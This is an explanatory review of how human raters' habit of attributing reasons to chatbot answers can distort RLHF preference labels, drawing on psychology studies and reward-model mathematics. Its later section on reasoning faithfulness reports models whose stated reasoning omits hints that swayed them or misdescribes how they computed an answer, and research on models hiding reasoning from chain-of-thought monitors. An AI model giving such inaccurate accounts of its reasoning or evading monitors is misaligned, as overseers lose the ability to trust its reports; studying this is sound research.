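# How Raters' Automatic Attribution of Reasons Shapes Human Preference Data

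## How human judgments become training labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers ask raters (called annotators or labelers in much of the literature) to compare answers. A recorded judgment that one answer is better than another is a preference label. Developers use these labels to fit a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

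Raters usually have little to go on except the text of an answer, which contains cues, or features that affect their judgment apart from the answer's quality. An explanation, a hedge such as "perhaps" or the word "I" can give a rater the impression that there are reasons behind the answer, as there would be behind a person's. Forming this impression is called reason attribution. If it raises the rating when the answer is no better for it, the developer records an error as a preference and trains on it. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because researchers can record ratings and missed errors but have to infer the impression that led to them.

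### From one comparison to a trained model

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) asked language models 85 questions based on misleading claims on Japanese social media, including whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. It is free, but one model answered that there is normally a fee. A developer can create a comparison by showing a rater a correct answer (A) beside that wrong one (B) and asking the rater to choose.

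Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, without a tie. In that work and others, developers then reduced the mark to a binary label that records only whether A or B won. This step discards the strength of the preference and whatever reason the rater had for it. The winning answer only had to beat the one beside it, and Lambert notes that both may be wrong.

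Developers collect thousands of such labels and fit a reward model to them. This is usually a language model adapted to take in a prompt and an answer and put out a single number. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B)

The left side is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. The answers' scores, q_A and q_B, can be any real numbers. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the rater picks A about 73% of the time; if it is 3 higher, about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score does not change the probability.

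The scores aren't known in advance, so training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula, which means minimizing −ln σ(q_chosen − q_rejected) across all the labels. Suppose the rater picked B, the wrong answer about the ambulance, but the reward model scored A one point higher. The penalty for that label is 1.31. It would be 0.31 if the model scored B one point higher, so training pushes B's score up and A's down. The Elo system for rating chess players amounts to fitting this formula one game at a time, according to *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a Stanford online textbook on preference learning.

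Random errors by raters do limited harm here. If raters pick the better answer 70% of the time, the fitted scores still put it ahead, given enough labels. But errors that most raters share distort the scores, because the formula has no separate term for a feature that sways raters without improving the answer. The feature's effect goes into q, where it can't be distinguished from quality.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Raters don't need to see any of these answers. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, but they depend on the same kind of label.

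OpenAI established this method for chatbots with InstructGPT in 2022. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, according to *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), a university lecture. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, so a large data set can reflect the judgment habits of a small group.

### Human labels in 2026

RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, divides post-training into three components: instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. RLHF dominates preference tuning. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as a program that compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Automatic checks can also produce preference pairs without a rater. In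 Lambert's example, a prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". A poem that meets the rule becomes the chosen answer, and one that does not becomes the rejected answer.

Developers also use AI feedback, in which another language model makes the comparisons. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that many new projects leave out human data because it is slow and expensive to collect. A small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000.

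AI developers still use human labels, though. Google's post-training data include human preference data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two responses. Lodoen and Orchard presume that the choice will help train a later reward model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data despite having the strongest models. They add that human judgment remains useful because no program can verify that a story is engaging.

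### What raters see, and for how long

Companies publish little about how they collect labels, so the data set from Wang and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA is unusually informative. It holds 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. A rater saw a conversation and two candidate replies, averaging about 1,700 characters each. The rater scored each reply from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and ticked boxes for particular faults. The rater then compared the replies, choosing one of three strengths of preference in either direction or rejecting both, and wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. Raters could use a search engine but not an AI tool.

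The instructions also ranked the grounds for a preference. Overall helpfulness came first, followed by correctness and then clarity, while length and complexity normally served only to break ties. Raters were generally to prefer replies that gained clarity through "relevant additional explanations". When a question had a false premise or no definite answer, they were generally to prefer the reply that addressed the problem. A rater who rewards an explanation or a hedge may therefore be following the instructions, so a higher rating for a reply with either cue isn't by itself evidence of a mistake.

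Three to five people judged each item. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments closest to one another and dropped items on which even those differed widely. Agreement in the remaining data was high (weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and the researchers credit the filtering for part of that. Such filtering removes careless raters but doesn't protect against an error that most raters share. For example, if an empty explanation impresses four raters out of five, the fifth rater's judgment is treated as the outlier.

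Most comparisons take minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters took about seven minutes on average to choose between two long answers about a source document, and agreed with one another only moderately. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities, with no facts to check, and took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair. Lawyers judging outputs for *JudgmentBench* (2026) were allowed up to 20 minutes per evaluation but averaged roughly five, based on their recorded hours. Commercial raters have sometimes had less time. Contractors assessing Google's chatbot Bard in 2023 occasionally had as little as three minutes, and Google's guidelines did not require them to check facts rigorously, according to Popular Science's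 *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

Fact-checking doesn't fit into that time. A reader takes in tone, structure and apparent confidence while reading, but has to search separately to check each factual claim. Niwa and colleagues found an average of 11.3 claims per answer. Checking one claim took each annotator about three minutes and cost about $7.50 in total, even though the researchers had already gathered candidate sources. At that rate, one person needs over half an hour to check an answer and more than an hour to check a pair.

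A sensible rater would check only the claims that directly answer the question, which are about a quarter of the total. That would still take roughly 17 minutes per pair, more than twice the time CH-Wang and colleagues recorded for an entire comparison. This ratio is only a rough guide, because these questions grew out of misinformation and may be harder to check than most. For 29% of the claims, the annotators could not tell from the sources they had whether the claim was true or false.

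Automation lowers costs, but checking misinformation still costs far more than producing it. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), the cheapest models produced an article of misinformation for about a tenth of a cent, and checking it with an AI agent cost more than 20 cents.

### Preferring, checking and overseeing

"Which answer is better?" can set a rater one of three quite different jobs.

Raters may be asked to state a preference. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better, a question no reference work can settle. Raters can still be inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and favored the same side in only 68% of 75 cases. But a change of mind doesn't show that either choice was wrong.

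Finding errors is different because raters' judgments can be checked against an independent standard. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one answer of each pair. Three non-expert raters called 18% of the pairs ties. When they did choose, they picked the answer without planted errors 76.83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that raters may miss a single false statement among many and fall back on writing style. That is plausible, but raters may also have rushed or not known the subject, and the percentage alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

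The hardest job for raters is overseeing a model whose work they could not have done themselves. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay by someone involved in the early work, treats human evaluation as part of the simplest plausible strategies for making AI systems do what people want. Humans, perhaps with help from AI, judge a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, so they need some idea of what the consequences will be. Findeis and colleagues point out that a rater who can't read a programming language may have to judge the code by higher-level features such as style. More time would help a rater look for errors in a familiar subject, but it helps much less when the rater cannot follow the work. The model's own account of what it did may then be most of the available evidence.

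Labeling projects mix different rating tasks. Wang and colleagues' raters assessed correctness and clarity separately, then combined them into one preference. A reward model trained on that preference gets only the combined judgment.

### What a label stands for

Whether a swayed judgment is an error depends on what the label was meant to record. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical analysis, distinguishes three possibilities.

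Under the extension model, raters stand in for the designers and try to choose as the designers would. The InstructGPT researchers, for example, wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they screened applicants partly by agreement with their own rankings. A designer who disagrees with a rater's label can overrule it.

Under the evidence model, a label is testimony about something independent of the designers, so it gives them a reason to change their minds. It may concern a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or what a community believes or prefers, such as whether an expression is offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work under this model because its researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter raters by agreement.

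The authority model treats raters more like a legislature. Their choices bind the designers because the raters are a representative sample of the public and the designers have agreed to respect their decisions. Coyne doubts that a single rater could have such authority. But a representative group's decision might settle how a model should behave on a politically contested question, even where no agreed standard could settle it.

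Suppose both answers in the ambulance example correctly state that the call is free, but one adds "because callers do not have to pay for it," and most raters prefer that answer. The addition is a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but no informative content.

Suppose raters prefer one of two equally accurate answers because it contains a phrase that sounds like an explanation but explains nothing. If the label is evidence about which answer is more accurate, the raters have made an error. If it extends the designers' judgment, they have also made an error, unless the designers would have fallen for the phrase too. Wang and colleagues asked for *relevant* explanations, which this phrase doesn't provide. But if the label is evidence about what people like, it may be correct. And if raters have authority over how a model should talk, a designer can't refute them by pointing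 out that the phrase is empty, because they may want answers that sound explained.

That defense has a limit, since Coyne holds that raters' discretion can be restricted and that their judgments must still reflect a reasonable view of the value in question. One could also argue that people who chose the longer answer because they thought it was better supported were mistaken about what they were choosing, as a misinformed voter can be. Whether such a mistake undermines their authority is a question of political philosophy that measuring the ratings cannot answer.

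Labeling instructions seldom make clear which model applies. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that this leaves a rater unsure whether to follow company policy, personal judgment or community standards. Coyne proposes splitting the task and collecting labels for each quality separately, with raters, instructions and checks suited to that quality. Factual accuracy would fall under the evidence model, while tone would mostly be judged by the designers' own preferences. Raters' preference for answers that sound reasoned could then influence a language model's style without counting as evidence that its answers are true.

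## What it is to attribute reasons to a text, and when it is sound

People usually explain what someone did by giving that person's reasons. For example, someone crossed the road because they wanted bread and the shop was on the other side. Nobody explains a sneeze this way, because people don't choose to sneeze. A rater who attributes reasons to an AI's answer treats the answer as something done for reasons, like crossing the road.

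### Reasons and mere causes

In *Folk Theory of Mind*, the psychologist Bertram Malle (2005) contrasts two explanations of behavior. "She bought milk because she wanted to make a cake" gives a reason, since she combined that desire with a belief about what a cake needs and decided to buy milk. "She was nervous because she really wanted to win the game" also mentions a desire, but gives only a cause, since people don't decide to be nervous.

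According to Malle, reason explanations have two defining features. The first is subjectivity, which means that the explanation cites considerations from the agent's own point of view. A student who rushed off because she thought she was late had that reason even if she was early. The second is rationality, which means that those considerations make the action reasonable. Rushing off would have made no sense if she had thought there was plenty of time. Mere causes need neither feature. Anne may invite Ben to dinner because she is friendly, but she doesn't deliberate about her friendliness. It helps explain why she had the reasons she did.

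Suppose a chatbot says that calling an ambulance in Japan is free "because taxes pay for the service". A rater attributes reasons to this answer by assuming that the system somehow took account of the fact about taxes, that this fact supports the answer, and that it led the system to give the answer. A rival, purely causal explanation is that the training text often contained "free" near "ambulance in Japan". The rater can't tell from the sentence which explanation is right, or whether both are partly right.

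Malle notes that speakers can mention a single reason and trust their listeners to supply the others. If a speaker says that the student hurried because she thought she was late, the listener infers that she wanted to be on time and believed that hurrying would help. A rater who reads an AI's answer in the same way will supply reasoning that isn't in the text.

*People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997) describes an experiment close to the rater's situation. People read that Anne drove above the speed limit or that Vince interrupted his mother, either of which could be deliberate or accidental. Each description came with a reason or with a mere cause. People judged the same behavior intentional when they read a reason and unintentional when they read a cause. The experiment used only two behaviors, both by humans, so it doesn't establish that a "because" has this effect in a chatbot's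 answer.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a related habit, the intentional stance. An observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's example, a chess computer's circuits and program are too complicated for an opponent to use in predicting its moves, but the opponent can look for the best move and expect the computer to play it. The opponent doesn't have to think that the computer really has beliefs. Datteri (2025) points out in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that few studies of human–robot interaction have tried to find out whether people think robots really have minds.

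The stance works against a strong chess computer because its moves are reliably good. It is riskier for a rater, because it assumes that the system is rational, and the rater is supposed to find out whether the answer is any good. However, Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that attributing mental states is separate from attributing rationality. A pedestrian might think that a self-driving car wants to avoid hurting people and still doubt that it will act sensibly on that desire. According to Datteri, studies of robots mostly test only whether people attribute mental states. Attributing reasons requires more, since a rater who thinks a chatbot "believes" nonsense has not credited it with reasons that support its answer.

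To address whether a machine could really have such reasons, *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) distinguishes the reasons why something happens from the reasons for which an agent acts. Oversleeping may explain why Sandis missed a lecture, but it isn't a consideration on which Sandis acted. If Sandis went to see a doctor because of constant oversleeping, the oversleeping would be a reason for which Sandis acted. A robot's programming and surroundings are reasons why it behaves as it does, but whether it can also act on considerations that it takes to favor the action is a further question.

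Research on raters can leave open whether a language model can act for reasons. Even if it can, a particular rationale may be an inaccurate account of those reasons, and if it can't, the rationale may still contain a good argument for the answer.

### Shapes, robots and cars

The classic evidence comes from a silent film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others described the actions of living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a room and then escapes.

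Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to interpret the movements as the actions of people. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 used words such as "aggressive" or "bully". Thirty-three said that the disc entered the house for protection or because the fight frightened it. These answers show how consistently people read the film, but not that they would have looked for motives unprompted, because Heider and Simmel asked for them.

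The descriptions from the 34 women given open instructions are better evidence of that, but they don't necessarily show what the women believed. Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chase" in their own summary of the film because a purely geometrical one would have been too hard to follow. Some of their participants may have chosen such words for the same reason.

*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) later compared robots directly with people. University students in Sweden saw pictures and short descriptions of eight events in a kitchen. In one, for example, "Ellis" mops the floor; in others, Ellis burns a cake or lies about having cooked dinner. Ellis was a person for 47 students and a humanoid robot for 43. On a seven-point scale, the students rated how intentional the behaviors were at 4.14 on average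 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. They thought the person had somewhat more control over the behavior (4.61 against 4.08).

The students also rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were for each event. Most of these ratings were similar for the person and the robot. Twelve differed by more than chance would readily explain, and nine of those concerned goals or personality. In all eight scenes, the students on average found personality a less plausible cause of the robot's behavior than of the person's. When the cake was burned, they thought a conscious goal was unlikely, but slightly more plausible for the robot than for the person. Zerka's (2023) doctoral dissertation similarly found that people read intention into ambiguous accidents at least as much for robots as for humans. Zerka suggests that people see a robot as a deliberate, programmed machine.

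Rating scales introduce the idea of a goal, so people's explanations in their own words are more informative. In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019), De Graaf and Malle found that people explained robots' behavior with the same conceptual tools they use for human behavior, including reasons, though not always at the same rates. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite this as evidence that people apply those tools spontaneously. But the participants had to give explanations, and a rater may give a score without explaining anything.

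People sometimes prefer mechanical explanations to mental ones. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, participants saw photographs of the humanoid robot iCub, judged whether a mental or a mechanical explanation fitted better, and leaned somewhat toward the mechanical one. People also vary in how much they read into a machine. Thellman and de Graaf report that 155 people watched a video of someone trying to deceive a robot by moving a ball while it looked away. Only 19% explained the robot's next action by saying that it believed it was being deceived. Those who did were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation, but the researchers did not control who made the attribution, so something else about those people could explain the difference.

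In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), 54 people watched short animations of traffic and wrote explanations of what one car did. Another 356 people rated the explanations. The more they thought an explanation was about the car's purpose, the better and more trustworthy they found it, and no other feature predicted their ratings as well. Whether the researchers had described the car as self-driving made no difference. But the writers knew the car's goal from the start, and raters who liked an explanation for some other reason may have seen more purpose in it as a result.

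These studies make it plausible that raters attribute reasons to written answers, because people read goals into things much less humanlike than a paragraph of fluent English. But none of the studies measured whether raters attribute reasons this way.

### What "automatic" means

Psychologists use "automatic" to mean several things that don't always occur together. *The four horsemen of automaticity* (Bargh, 1994) lists four: people may be unaware of a process, not intend it, need little attention for it, or be unable to control it. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear with little attention but can stop doing so at will.

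The film gives the best evidence that the attribution is *unintended*. Heider and Simmel asked the 34 women what happened, not what the shapes wanted, and nearly all described agents. According to Varrier and Finn (2022), the effect also appears across ages and cultures, though individuals differ in how readily they see social interactions in such films.

The evidence on speed and effort is mixed. A review by Torabian and Grossman (2023), *When shapes are more than shapes*, reports that people reflexively see a shape as alive when it starts moving by itself or turns to avoid a barrier. Judging how shapes interact also seems to draw on slower reasoning, since people's judgments change when the same film runs backward. In *Is action understanding an automatic process?*, Thompson, Long and colleagues had people identify actions and intentions while doing a second task, and concluded that identifying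 them takes cognitive as well as perceptual processing. In other experiments, people were worse at tracking someone else's beliefs while holding information in memory. If reason attribution takes similar effort, a hurried rater might do less of it.

It is unclear whether attributing reasons to a text is hard to suppress. Shapes that seem alive affect people's movements even when people try to ignore them, but responding to apparent life is very different from crediting something with an argument. One of Heider and Simmel's participants was also able to describe the triangles simply as shapes.

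*Unnoticed* is the hardest feature to establish. Malle holds that people choose between reasons and causes largely unconsciously, once they have judged whether a behavior was intentional. But people can be well aware of what they are doing. One woman in the film study wrote a mock melodrama about "Lovers in the two-dimensional world" and plainly didn't think she had watched a love affair. *Beyond avatars and arrows* (Westra, Terrizzi and colleagues, 2021) describes a continuing dispute over whether people read minds rapidly and unconsciously, because simpler processes might produce the same results in many of the tasks.

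The evidence supports calling reason attribution automatic in the sense that people often do it without being asked. Whether raters comparing two chatbot answers also do it quickly, effortlessly, unavoidably or without noticing is an open question. This matters a lot in practice, because an instruction to ignore explanations might work if raters can control the habit but would do little if they can't.

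### Other explanations of the same ratings

Suppose raters score an answer higher when it comes with an explanation, even an empty one. Reason attribution would produce that result, but so would several other tendencies.

Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to things that aren't human, is broader than attributing reasons because it includes feelings, personality and moral worth. The two overlap, since one motive for anthropomorphism is wanting to explain behavior (Harris, 2020). But people can credit a machine with thoughts while denying it feelings. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most of the humanlike explanations that people expected of robots concerned perception, desire or thinking, and very few mentioned feeling or choice. Conversely, a user may find a chatbot warm and still think its argument poor.

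The halo effect is the tendency for a good impression in one respect to raise judgments in others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality rated him highly on most others. A tidy explanation could give raters a good general impression that raises their ratings of accuracy, without their thinking about how the system reached its answer.

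Ease of reading has a similar effect. People tend to judge a statement as more likely to be true when it is easier to process, and an explanation can make an answer easier to follow.

Attribute substitution, which Kahneman and Frederick described in 2002, means answering an easier question in place of a hard one. A rater who can't tell whether an answer is correct may instead judge whether it sounds well reasoned. This is more an account of how reason attribution could affect a rating than a rival to it. The rater forms an impression that there are reasons, then uses that impression in place of a judgment about accuracy.

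An experiment could separate most of these by showing three groups of raters the same set of answers. The first group sees each answer alone. The second sees it with a placebic explanation, such as "because callers do not have to pay for it". The third sees it with a sentence that is equally long and easy to read but isn't worded as a reason, such as "That is the position for callers who need one." If both additions raise ratings equally, length and ease of reading are enough to explain the effect.

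If the placebic explanation does better, the researchers can tell half the raters in each of the last two groups that a separate program adds the extra sentence to every answer, right or wrong. The wording is unchanged, so it is just as easy to read, but these raters now know that the "because" did not come from whatever produced the answer. If the placebic explanation's advantage came from reason attribution, that advantage should shrink. The group with the other sentence serves as a check, because learning about the program might make raters distrust any added sentence.

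Another measure could help distinguish attributing a reason to the system from forming a good general impression of it. If a person does something for a reason, taking away the reason should often change what the person does. Researchers could show raters the explanation about taxes and ask what the system would answer if taxes stopped paying for ambulances. For comparison, they could ask what it would answer if an equally relevant fact that the explanation leaves out were to change. Raters who attribute the stated reason should expect the answer to depend more on the fact the explanation mentions. A halo alone would not lead them to expect this, but it should raise their ratings of unrelated qualities such as politeness, which researchers could also collect.

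Testing for anthropomorphism requires a separate comparison, in which raters see the same answers, with and without an explanation, from a system with a human name and from one without. If the name raises ratings equally whether or not there is an explanation, raters are responding to apparent humanity and not to apparent reasons. Attribute substitution is harder to isolate, because giving raters the correct answer should weaken it but would also weaken any other influence that depends on their not knowing the answer.

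### Three test cases

Philosophers distinguish several senses of "reason." *Can affordances be reasons?*, a paper on the theory of action, separates an explanatory reason, which explains why someone does something, from a motivating reason, for which they do it. A justifying reason counts in favor of an action whether or not anyone acts on it. A rationale can supply one of these kinds of reason without the others.

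Imagine a calculator that adds a "because" to every result, as in "56, because 7 × 8 = 56". Calculators are reliable at multiplication, so someone can rightly trust the 56 without attributing reasons. It would be a mistake to trust the 56 *more* because of the added words, since the maker programmed the calculator to print them and they played no part in the multiplication. A high rating for an answer with an explanation therefore doesn't by itself show that the rater attributed reasons.

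Suppose a student recites from memory a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, without understanding it. The proof is still valid, and a listener who follows each step has a justifying reason to believe the theorem without having to credit the student with anything. But the listener would be wrong to expect the student to prove the next theorem. The student's understanding is therefore irrelevant to a rater judging the proof, but it matters a great deal to a rater judging whether to rely on the student.

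The last case is a correct rationale written after the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method is correct and also gives 95, but the model hadn't used it.

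If a rater believes that rationale, they attribute the wrong reasons to a right answer. The mistake does no harm to a preference label on this one sum, but it could do harm in oversight, where someone may use the rationale to predict which sums the model will get wrong. They would naturally guess sums where it is easy to slip in carrying, which the model doesn't do.

A rater can rate a text correctly after attributing the wrong reasons to it, or incorrectly after attributing the right ones. For example, a model may faithfully report the bad argument that led it to a false answer, and a rater may correctly take that argument to be the model's reason but still rate the answer too highly.

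### When a rationale is evidence

A rater who can't check an answer may still learn something from its rationale. How much the rater can learn depends on how often similar rationales accompany right answers and how often they accompany wrong ones.

Take some made-up figures. A rater knows that a model answers 70% of a certain type of question correctly. A sound-looking rationale accompanies 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right, and 630 of those have such a rationale. So do 180 of the 300 wrong answers. The probability that an answer with a sound-looking rationale is right is:

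P(right | rationale) = 630 / (630 + 180) ≈ 0.78

Seeing a rationale should raise the rater's confidence only from 0.70 to 0.78, because most wrong answers look well reasoned too. Seeing no rationale should have a larger effect, lowering confidence to 0.37, because 70 right answers and 120 wrong ones lack a rationale.

How much the rater's confidence should rise depends only on the ratio of the two rates, 90 to 60. Multiplying the original odds of 7 to 3 by 1.5 gives 3.5 to 1, which is 0.78 again. Now suppose that the model changes and attaches equally sound-looking rationales to all its answers. The ratio is then 1, so the rationale is no evidence that an answer is right, and confidence should stay at 0.70. A rater who keeps the old habit will be 78% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time, and won't be able to detect the mistake from any single answer.

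This makes attributing reasons a sensible habit in some settings and a bad one in others. Malle noted in a 1997 paper that people can't freely invent reasons, because others test them for consistency. In his example, Anne says she went to the kitchen to get water for Ben's plants. Ben can ask since when she has cared about his plants, point out that they aren't dry, or ask why she was watering them at four in the morning. A rater with one answer from a chatbot has no shared history to test it against. A language model can also write a fluent rationale for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one.

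Such rationales can meet readers' own standards. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni found that people judge explanations of others' behavior by their simplicity and by whether the stated motives would make the behavior rational. When explanations differed in what they said someone knew, only the second standard seemed to matter. An explanation can meet both standards and still be false. A language model that has learned from many human explanations should be good at producing ones that meet both.

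Checking the rationale changes the figures. Suppose the rater goes through each step, and 90% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones pass. An answer that passes is then about 95% likely to be right. The text is the same, but the rater has learned whether the argument holds up rather than whether it looks sound. Checking takes time, which raters often don't have.

When someone is judging whether an answer is correct, a rationale is good evidence to the extent that it separates right answers from wrong ones, so this calculation doesn't include faithfulness. A rationale written after the fact is good evidence if right answers are easier to defend than wrong ones, while a faithful one is poor evidence if the model often reasons badly and reports it well. Faithfulness matters when someone wants to know why the model answered as it did, and so how it will behave next time.

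### How faithful stated reasoning is

A researcher can't compare a rationale with the model's reasons directly, so most experiments change something that should matter and check whether the text reflects the change.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' reasoning traces mention the hints that influence their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should have mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The unfaithful traces were also longer on average than the faithful ones, so a reader who took length as a sign of openness would have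 been misled.

Researchers can also catch unfaithful reasoning without planting anything, by looking for contradictions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. They must have reached at least one of those answers in some way other than the argument they gave. The researchers found this pattern in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on.

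The two studies' results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet seem to conflict because the studies measure different things. A model can be consistent across reworded questions and still leave out an influence that it did not need to mention. Neither percentage is a general rate of faithfulness, and both studies tested models that their developers have since replaced.

Traces seem more informative when a model can't solve a problem without writing out its work. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes traces that rationalize an answer from traces that compute it. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but if using the hint takes several steps, it generally has to write them down, where a monitor can see them. The researchers could get models to hide such reasoning, but only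 with considerable help, such as detailed instructions or repeated training against the monitor. The evaluation group METR reached a similar conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When METR made the hints complicated enough that models needed the trace to use them, the traces almost always showed that the models had used them.

This helps explain an awkward result from Chen and colleagues, who found that traces were *less* faithful on harder questions. Their hints gave the answer away, so the model didn't need the trace to reach the hinted answer, however hard the question was.

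A trace that helps produce an answer can still contain omissions and mistakes, but readers can check something that contributed to the answer. A trace is most likely to contribute when the task is a long calculation or a difficult program, and least likely when it is a short factual question like the one about ambulances, which a model can answer without writing any reasoning. A "because" after such a short answer may be only a sentence that usually follows answers of that kind.

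## Explanations and reasoning traces shown with an answer

The most direct way to test whether people respond to the form of a reason is to give them a reason that has no content. Psychologists first did this in an experiment involving a photocopier, long before people rated chatbots.

### Empty reasons at a copying machine

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether people can respond to a request without taking in what it means. In a university library in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only how many pages the experimenter had and the question "May I use the xerox machine?" Others heard the same question with "because I have to make copies" added, a placebic explanation, since making copies is the only reason to use the machine. The rest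 heard "because I'm in a rush", which is a real reason.

Langer and colleagues suspected that people follow a script in which a favor plus a reason leads to a yes, whatever the reason is. They also expected people to start thinking once the favor cost them something. A favor was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. These are the shares of people who agreed:

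| Reason given | Small favor | Large favor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favor was small. When the favor was large, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason, and the real reason seemed to do better than both. The experiment is famous for the small-favor result, but even the researchers held that the content of a reason matters when people have something to lose.

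The small-favor result also rests on very few people. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), calculated that the gap of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14 points. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves such a figure, and researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors, which this one only just reaches. The claim that an empty reason helps more with small favors than with large ones is even less certain, because that difference has a standard error of 19 points. With small and large favors combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one. Gelman concludes that such noisy data can't support the claim, popular in business books, that "because" is a magic word, but he doesn't conclude that Langer and colleagues were wrong.

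Langer and colleagues also tested written messages, which are closer to what a rater reads. They mailed a pointless questionnaire to doctors and to people picked at random from the telephone directory. Some cover letters had a familiar form, such as a signed polite request, while others had an odd one, such as a signed demand. As the researchers had predicted, doctors returned more of the questionnaires with familiar letters (55%) than of those with odd letters (32%). People from the telephone directory did the opposite, returning 20% of those with familiar letters and 37% of those with odd ones. Langer and colleagues suggested afterward that different people are used to different kinds of letter. That may be right, but an explanation made after the result supports a theory less strongly than a successful prediction does.

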